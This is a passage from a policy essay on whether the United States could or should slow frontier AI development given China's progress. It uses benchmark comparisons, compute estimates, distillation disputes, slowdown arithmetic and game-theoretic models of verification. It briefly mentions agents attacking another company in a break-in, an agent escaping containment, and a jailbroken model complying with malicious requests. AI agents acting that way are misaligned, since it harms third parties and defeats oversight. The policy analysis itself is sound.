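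Huang and Trump oppose any slowdown, while Amodei opposes only one that would give China the lead. Evidence that China would reciprocate should therefore matter to Amodei but make little difference to Huang. Bessent is harder to classify. His stated objection is that China will not pause, which suggests that a credible Chinese offer would matter to him, but he has not said that he would accept one.

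People also make this argument in disputes that have little to do with frontier research. When New York paused the construction of AI data centres in July 2026, Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). Pausing construction in one state is much less than giving up the US lead, and the argument needs extra premises to connect the two.

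### Would China keep going?

People tend to merge the claim that China would keep going if the United States stopped alone with the claim that China would refuse to stop even in exchange for an American stop. The first claim is plausible, since a country that is behind gains when the leader stands still, and it is enough to support the argument against slowing alone. Ruling out a deal requires the second claim, and the evidence for that is thin. Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a mutual slowdown, so nobody has seen Beijing turn one down.

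Each side says a slowdown would help the other. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. They can't easily both be right about who would gain. The Chinese foreign ministry also objected to the essay, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). But the essay also demanded cutting off China's chips, so we can learn little from an angry response to it about how Beijing would respond to a balanced offer.

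China's answer may depend on the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. Salib is pessimistic about Beijing but still treats Chinese behaviour as something American policy can change. Smith thinks beliefs matter too, and wants Americans to make China "properly scared" of AI. If Chinese leaders came to think they could lose control of their own systems, they would have a reason to slow down that did not depend on trusting Washington.

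Amodei replied in January that AI has enormous economic and military value and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal. This is a serious reply, because the United States could not rely on even a sincere Chinese promise if nobody could check it. But it replaces the claim that China will not slow down with the claim that the United States could not tell whether China had. Better methods of checking could make the second claim false even if Beijing's attitude did not change.

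Anthropic in particular faces another difficulty, because it maintains that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by distilling American models and using them to speed up their own research. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China once its engineers had learned what they could from the latest American releases, because they would have less to copy even if they were still trying to go fast. Anthropic could answer that these laboratories also have world-class researchers, as its paper acknowledges. The effect of an American slowdown on China, and whether China could overtake at all, therefore depend a good deal on how much of China's speed comes from copying.

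### Is second place worse than the danger?

This premise depends on a comparison of two risks. Suppose that if the United States slowed down alone, the chance that China gets to very powerful AI first would rise by 20 percentage points, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control would fall by 10 points. Racing would then be the better choice only if a Chinese victory were more than half as bad as the catastrophe. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show that an argument for racing has to establish how much worse a Chinese victory would be, and how much slowing down would change each risk.

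The main objection is that an uncontrolled AI system would harm both countries, whichever one built it. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company's agents attacked another American company. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related point against Amodei in *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, arguing that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition".

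Amodei does not deny any of this, but he argues that authoritarian control of powerful AI is a separate and lasting harm. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A government with automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would not face such refusals, and its subjects might never be able to remove it. He also worries that if an authoritarian country reached recursive self-improvement first, others might never catch up. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana expressed the same fear in remarks that his office published as *Exclusive* (2026), saying that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us".

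That is a good reason to care who is ahead, but it supports the premise less than it seems to. Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, so an American victory would not remove the danger. He also thinks AI-enabled repression may be "the default outcome" inside China and other autocracies, and that it could happen even if rival powers were evenly matched. An American lead might prevent China from extending that control to everyone else, but it would not by itself free people in China from it.

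The case for racing China depends on whether second place means defeat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises an assumption it finds common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first gets something like human-level general AI wins. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States and was not conquered in between. Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter an AI-armed aggressor, because AI might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He says he is not sure of this, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

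A more practical reply is that a slowdown would not reduce the danger if a less careful Chinese laboratory took the lead. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by the federal centre CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is decent evidence that American laboratories guard better against misuse. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because refusing a criminal's request is a different skill from keeping an agent inside its test environment, and the best-known failure to contain an agent so far was American.

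The claim that America must race because China will is far from obvious to anyone who accepts a real chance of losing control of AI. It is most convincing against a long unilateral stop that Chinese laboratories could use to get well ahead, and least convincing against a short delay that didn't change which country was ahead.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy, Amodei suggested that the United States could use six months of a two-year lead to work on safety. This is the most attractive part of the argument, because it makes racing now a way to be careful later. The reasoning works best when the lead is real but fragile, since a small lead leaves little time for safety work and an already large one would let the United States slow down without racing first. Bessent may see the lead this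 way. In April he dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly, according to the Miami Herald, in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. By June he was calling China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

Countries and companies seldom use a lead to take precautions. In 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, but it only asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release.

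Anthropic's picture of success has the same problem, because nobody in it slows down. In the good scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is still growing. Democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules and norms, American companies sell AI to the world, and the armed forces gain a powerful deterrent. The paper also describes a cycle in which the lead strengthens the American coalition and the coalition strengthens the lead, which seems like a reason to keep extending the lead.

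Part of the difficulty is that several companies share the American lead, so a company that slowed down alone would mostly give up its own lead over its American rivals. Amodei recognised this in January and wanted a common legal framework to govern the race among companies in democracies. He also said that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules his company had proposed.

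There is some evidence, though, that a lead over China is useful. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had been about to release an equally capable model, holding Mythos back would have achieved much less. Representative Brian Mast has argued that even a six-day lead matters, because defenders could use the time to find and fix weaknesses.

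So people do sometimes use a lead for safety. But when Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, it could keep developing its next model. Giving up months of a lead to slow development is a much larger sacrifice. The argument would be stronger if its supporters said in advance how large a lead would be enough and what they would do once they had it.

Amodei's preferred way to widen the US lead is export controls, which slow China down. If they work as well as he believes, the United States could increase its lead without going any faster itself. This supports strict controls on chips, which Nvidia opposes, but not moving "as fast as we can".

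### Does race talk create the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has long argued that talk of a race is dangerous in itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that even without an actual race, such talk can make countries feel insecure and make it harder to discuss cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and disputed the evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

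Some fear a cycle in which American officials say that China is racing, restrict its access to chips and tell American companies to hurry. Chinese officials would see this as an attempt to hold China back, so they would invest more in AI, and American officials would cite that investment as proof that they were right. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of contributing to this cycle by agitating for an AI cold war while denying that he is doing so.

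Anthropic's partial answer is that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a large state fund for semiconductors years before the United States imposed its chip controls, so American policy cannot have created those ambitions. That is right, but Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing for superintelligence, and wanting a domestic chip industry does not show that it is. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, so its paper describes a continuing contest instead. But without a finish line, it is even harder to say when anyone could safely slow down.

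Other critics point out that business leaders who face new rules have an interest in claiming that the rules would help China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation.

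The critics are right about the interest, but that doesn't make the claim false, and the other side has interests too. Anthropic asks for regulation while making much of the same argument about China, and the chip controls it wants would also weaken its Chinese competitors. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Huang, who profits when companies buy more chips, has suggested that the alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. Mixed motives on every side are a reason to check the evidence more carefully rather than judge the claim by who makes it.

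The better criticism is that fear of China can stop governments from adopting rules that would have little downside for the United States. Anthropic itself says that governments in a close race could become reluctant to encourage responsible development, for fear of falling behind. Fear alone can have this effect, whether or not China is actually close.

### The missile gap

Americans have raced on a mistaken estimate before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following August, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the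 estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had dozens.

The estimates went wrong in ways that could happen again with AI. Analysts could not see how many missiles Soviet factories were building, so they worked from how many the factories could build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, misled them further by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to get more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest figures. Photographs from secret spy-plane flights gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. Chinese AI companies have similar reasons to boast about their progress, and some American companies have reasons to believe those claims.

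Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the Kennedy administration expanded the American missile programme anyway. The United States eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up explains only part of this, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to build. Still, when the United States discovered that it had a large lead, it tried to get further ahead. That is a reason to doubt that a country leading in AI would use its lead to be more cautious.

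Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the next month. The missile gap is therefore no reason to assume that China is far behind in AI, since a government that slowed down because it wrongly thought its lead was safe could lose that lead. But before basing a policy on an estimate of the gap, it is still worth asking who produced the estimate and what evidence they had.

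## How far behind China is, and what the lead could pay for

Estimates of the American lead in AI range from a couple of weeks to a year. Most comparisons of released models put it between four and eight months, but China is much further behind in computing power. The size of the lead limits how long the United States could slow down by itself before a Chinese laboratory caught up.

### Months behind on tests

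In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre found that the strongest Chinese model it had tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind leading US models. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The centre combined the results using a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task rises with θ − δ along an S-shaped curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

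In DeepSeek's own results, the same model matches American models only two months old. Both sets of results can be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

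Some published figures make the gap look tiny because they measure scores rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found that Chinese models trailed by 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its figure was about 3%, as reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). On a test that the leading models have nearly mastered, a weaker model can score within 3% of them and still be many months behind on harder work. The steady fall in these figures is some evidence that China is catching up, but it doesn't show that the lead has almost gone.

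Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, it found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months, with a gap of eight points on the index. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes about seven months. A four-month lag is consistent with an eight-point gap if the frontier has recently moved faster than that average. China could then be four months behind and still need more than four months to reach today's frontier.

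China Daily reported that Zhang Yaqin, founder of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts China two to three months behind the United States. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated a gap of three to 12 months. Chinese editors introduced a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) and told readers to treat the report as a product of adversarial thinking.

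Forecasts of the gap between Chinese and American models have been less reliable than measurements of it. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but by Epoch AI's index it did not. By late November 2026, the worry was instead that China would fall behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

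### The release of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. American officials and company leaders had taken comfort in a supposed lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, declared that China had caught up, as described in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

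Kimi K3 did take first place on one prominent test, in which people judge models' work on the visible parts of websites and apps. On a broader index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI had published results for GPT-5.5 by May 1, so by that measure Kimi K3 was at least 11 weeks behind.

Kimi K3 did much worse on other tests. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of its hacking skills. Kimi K3 failed to use any of 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser to run code of its own choosing, while the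 best American models succeeded with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. These are preliminary results from a few tests, but the difference is large.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged the model to be at least four months behind overall, and his best guess was six. That estimate seems about right because it accounts for the model's failures as well as its first place.

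All these comparisons cover released models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released. Two weeks after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI said an internal version of its next model, Astra, had produced advances on ten open mathematical problems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The gap between American and Chinese companies' internal models may therefore be larger than the gap between their released ones. But Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and outsiders can't measure either side's unreleased models.

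### Chips and data centres

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the site for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using satellite photographs. They identified the rooftop cooling units and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled the buildings.

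The Horinger site in China has an estimated computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, a gap of nearly four doublings, or about 27 months at that rate. The largest site in August 2024 had almost exactly the capacity Horinger has now, so both comparisons put China's largest sites more than two years behind.

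The national gap is smaller. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China roughly 15%. China is also still building, and DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster of at least 160,000 new Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Projections in *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) imply that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would add roughly as much compute as Horinger.

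China's trouble making chips will probably widen the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei in 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's.

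The US could lose much of its lead by allowing chip sales to China. If it let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### How China stays close with less compute

China is two years behind in its largest data centres but only months behind in its models, partly because following takes less work than leading. Laboratories on both sides publish some of their methods, and a follower can skip the experiments that failed. Chinese engineers have also been inventive. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, points out that American laboratories have adopted several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered.

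Chinese companies also use American chips, some smuggled and others rented. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American rules do not cap how much computing power a Chinese customer may rent from data centres abroad, even on Nvidia's newest chips. Its author knows of no public figure for how much they rent. Counts of the chips inside China therefore understate, by an unknown amount, the computing power its laboratories can use.

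Distillation is the most disputed explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the charge. American companies block most requests for help with hacking, so a model distilled from theirs would have few examples to learn from. But a laboratory with less compute might also produce a model that is worse at hacking, even if it copied nothing.

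China's commerce ministry has responded to such charges by accusing Washington of double standards. In 2025, DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data came from the web, which contains text written by other AI systems. Huxiu's editors argue that American hawks describe Chinese AI as a threat to lobby for suppressing it.

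Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it can see its own traffic, which outsiders can't. It could tell from its logs that somebody questioned Claude on a huge scale, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and it is hard to be more precise with the public evidence.

### American companies that use Chinese models

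A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models, and the committee found no American open-weight model that competes at the same price and performance. The report's examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

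Chinese models are not always cheaper. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run on a test of office work, where it took nearly an hour per task.

This makes a slowdown more expensive for American companies. Many customers do not need the best model. If American companies stopped improving their models, some of these customers would switch to Chinese ones well before China reached the frontier, and their money would help pay for Chinese research.

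### Could the United States slow down alone?

Until the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index came from the United States. The mtslive essay suggests that the United States might be able to slow the frontier everywhere by slowing down alone, without a treaty, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

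Copying is a sensible way to save compute while someone else is ahead, so China's past reliance on it doesn't prove that China needs to copy. If American models stopped improving, a lab such as Moonshot could spend more on its own research, and it has a strong model to help.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the American companies slow. The essay suggests they could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would give China less to copy and protect the American lead, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since the companies would still be using their most powerful systems to build the next ones.

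### The arithmetic of a lead

If the United States leads by L months and slows to a fraction s of its normal pace while China continues at full speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months each month. China catches up after L/(1 − s) months. For example, an eight-month lead would last 16 months if the United States slowed to half its normal pace.

Suppose that a share f of China's progress comes from copying American models, and that this part slows down when America does. China's pace then falls to (1 − f) + fs, which exceeds the American pace, s, by (1 − f)(1 − s). China therefore catches up after L/((1 − f)(1 − s)) months. If half of its progress comes from copying, catching up takes 32 months instead of 16.

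| American pace | 4-month lead, no copying | 4-month lead, half copied | 8-month lead, no copying | 8-month lead, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 40 months | 80 months | 80 months | 160 months |
| Half of normal | 8 months | 16 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They depend most on the share of China's progress that comes from copying. With an eight-month US lead and the US at half pace, China catches up in 20 months if a fifth of its progress is copied, and in 80 months if four fifths is. Nobody has measured that share, and it would probably shrink as China caught up and had less left to copy, so the longer times in the table are probably overestimates. The formula also assumes that China's own research keeps a steady pace, which would stop being true if AI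 began to speed it up.

The arithmetic helps explain why Amodei wants both to crack down on distillation and to slow down. If half of China's progress comes from copying and the United States could stop all the copying, China would advance at half speed until it found a substitute. American companies could then slow down equally without losing any of their lead.

A slowdown is also meant to delay dangerous AI. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months at full speed, or in 24 months at half speed. If China were eight months behind and copied nothing, it would reach that level in 20 months, so the world would gain only eight months. Slowing down further would not help, because China would still get there in 20 months. If China copies nothing, a unilateral slowdown can delay the danger by no more than the length of the lead, and eight months is less than the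 extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

Even on low estimates of its lead, the United States could delay briefly and stay ahead. If every American laboratory stopped completely for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay in training its next model, the country would lose at most six weeks of its lead. Zhang estimates that lead at two to three months, so the United States would still be ahead.

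## When two rivals can keep to a mutual slowdown

A slowdown that gains more time than the American lead allows has to include China. Whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do best by racing whatever the other did, depends on what their governments believe about AI. Many people assume they face one, and so doubt that a pact could last. Axios called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in July 2026. With other beliefs, the two governments might keep to a slowdown with little enforcement, or have no interest in one.

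### Three games with the same players

Suppose the United States and China must each choose to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. A mutual slowdown scores 0 for both, the baseline for the other outcomes. If the AI stays under control, the winner of the race scores 100 and the loser scores −20. If it doesn't, both countries score −900, whichever of them built it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The scores are invented, but the structure comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher.

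Now suppose both governments think that racing carries a 5% risk of losing control. A country that races alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50. Its rival can expect 0.95 × (−20) − 0.05 × 900 = −64. If both race, each can expect 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 900 = −7, where 40 is the average of the scores for winning and losing. The American score comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | China slows | China races |
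|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −64, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, −64 | −7, −7 |

If China slows, the United States gets 50 by racing and 0 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets −7 by racing and −64 by slowing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets −7, when each could have had 0 if both had slowed.

If both governments put the risk at 20%, the game changes.

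| Stag hunt (20% risk) | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −196, −100 |
| **US races** | −100, −196 | −148, −148 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. In an AI race of this kind, a country that is sure its rival will slow does best to slow too, because winning is no longer worth the risk, but a country that expects its rival to race still does better to race. A mutual slowdown and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

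If both governments think there is no risk, they are in a deadlock.

| Deadlock (no risk) | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −20, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, −20 | 40, 40 |

Each country prefers to race no matter what the other does, and both prefer a mutual race to a mutual slowdown, so they have nothing to negotiate.

### What moves countries from one game to another

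With these scores, the game is a deadlock below a risk of about 4%, a prisoner's dilemma between about 4% and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. At Jensen Huang's estimate of zero risk, it is a deadlock. The 10% threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe, or 100/(100 + 900). If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game would become a stag hunt at a risk of 1%.

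The essay uses this result to dispute Hunter Ash's claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That claim would be right only if winning were at least as good as catastrophe is bad. One reader replied that a leader who expected AI to let them live more or less forever might value winning that much.

The essay also argues that cooperation is feasible because Amodei and Musk, who both head AI companies, have put the risk at 10% or more. But governments would have to make the deal, and President Trump has called the idea of a slowdown a hoax. Still, beliefs can change quickly, as Amodei's did between January and September 2026.

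In the essay's model, how bad it is to lose does not affect the 10% threshold, because restraint means nobody builds the system. Pacing is different because development continues and someone still builds it first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a choice closer to pacing. The first country to build human-level general AI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

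For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, a country gains 24 by accelerating alone. If the runner-up gets 60 instead of 20, the gain falls to 12. So the fear of coming second does matter when a slowdown only delays AI, and a promise to share the benefits could make cheating less attractive.

All these games treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a leader and a laggard, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, its formulas imply that two equal rivals would keep to a joint pause if they thought catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. As the gap widens, the leader becomes willing to pause even if it thinks catastrophe would be only slightly bad, since it will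 probably win anyway. The laggard's threshold rises towards 4.2, because most of its chance of winning comes from racing. On this model, China, as the laggard, would be harder to persuade than the United States. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, has a more optimistic result for laggards. It finds that a laggard will leave a risky technology alone until it has caught up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is fairly weak.

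Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. Much of their evidence, including open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, is from 2023 and 2024. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Washington believes now.

### When honesty pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, a slowdown can last only if something makes cheating unattractive. Suppose a country that cheats in secret gains G if it gets away with it and loses L if its rival catches it in time, which happens with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Honesty pays when that is below zero, which means when

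p > G/(G + L).

If G is 30 and L is 70, honesty is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 0.3. If G is 90 and L is 10, the chance has to exceed 0.9.

The prisoner's dilemma above shows why a threat to resume racing is a weak punishment. A cheater gains 50 if nobody notices, but loses only 7 if its rival notices and starts racing too. Keeping to the slowdown is therefore the better choice only if the chance of detection is above 50/57, or about 0.88. If the rival could impose a further loss of 50, for example through trade, the required chance would fall to 50/107, or about 0.47.

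False alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest, because a country that expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. In the example with G = 30 and L = 70, if an honest country has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and losing L, the required detection rate rises from 0.3 to 0.37.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, bases a proposal on the same idea. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the rational choice. Inspectors could help a good deal with detection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing.

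In a stag hunt, G is negative because a country that secretly raced would expose itself to a risk it considers too high. Punishment is therefore unnecessary, but detection still matters because it reassures the other side.

### Breakout time

Catching a cheater helps only if the other side still has time to respond. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to gain an advantage that the others cannot undo. In the nuclear talks with Iran, it meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials said the 2015 agreement lengthened it from two or three months to about a year.

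Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret AI project, and a government needs three months to respond. If breakout takes 12 months, inspectors must discover the project in the first nine, and the chance that they do is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If breakout takes five months, they have only the first two, and the chance is 36%. The trade penalty above required a 47% chance of timely discovery, so the pact would hold in the first case and fail in the second, although the inspectors are equally good in both.

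For AI, breakout time depends partly on when the slowdown starts. Countries that stop just short of a dangerous level could reach it soon after they resume. Recursive self-improvement and a large stock of idle chips would shorten the time further. The United States is months ahead and has far more compute, so its breakout time would be shorter than China's, and Beijing would have more reason to fear an American breakout than Washington would have to fear a Chinese one.

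Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement would be very unstable because breakout is "too easy". Ash makes the related point that once one country has switched on a system, its rival cannot retaliate by starting to build its own. The essay's threshold does not really resolve these objections, because it identifies when a government would not want to cheat, but the rival may not know how that government judges the danger.

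Abraham and colleagues find a similar problem when they let the game run for many rounds. Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain a slowdown by threatening to race forever if the other cheats. But the game ends when human-level AI arrives, so the threat weakens as that becomes more likely to happen in the next round. A slowdown should therefore be easier to keep if it starts while human-level AI is still far off.

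### The security dilemma

Two countries can race even if both would rather not. In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both become less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

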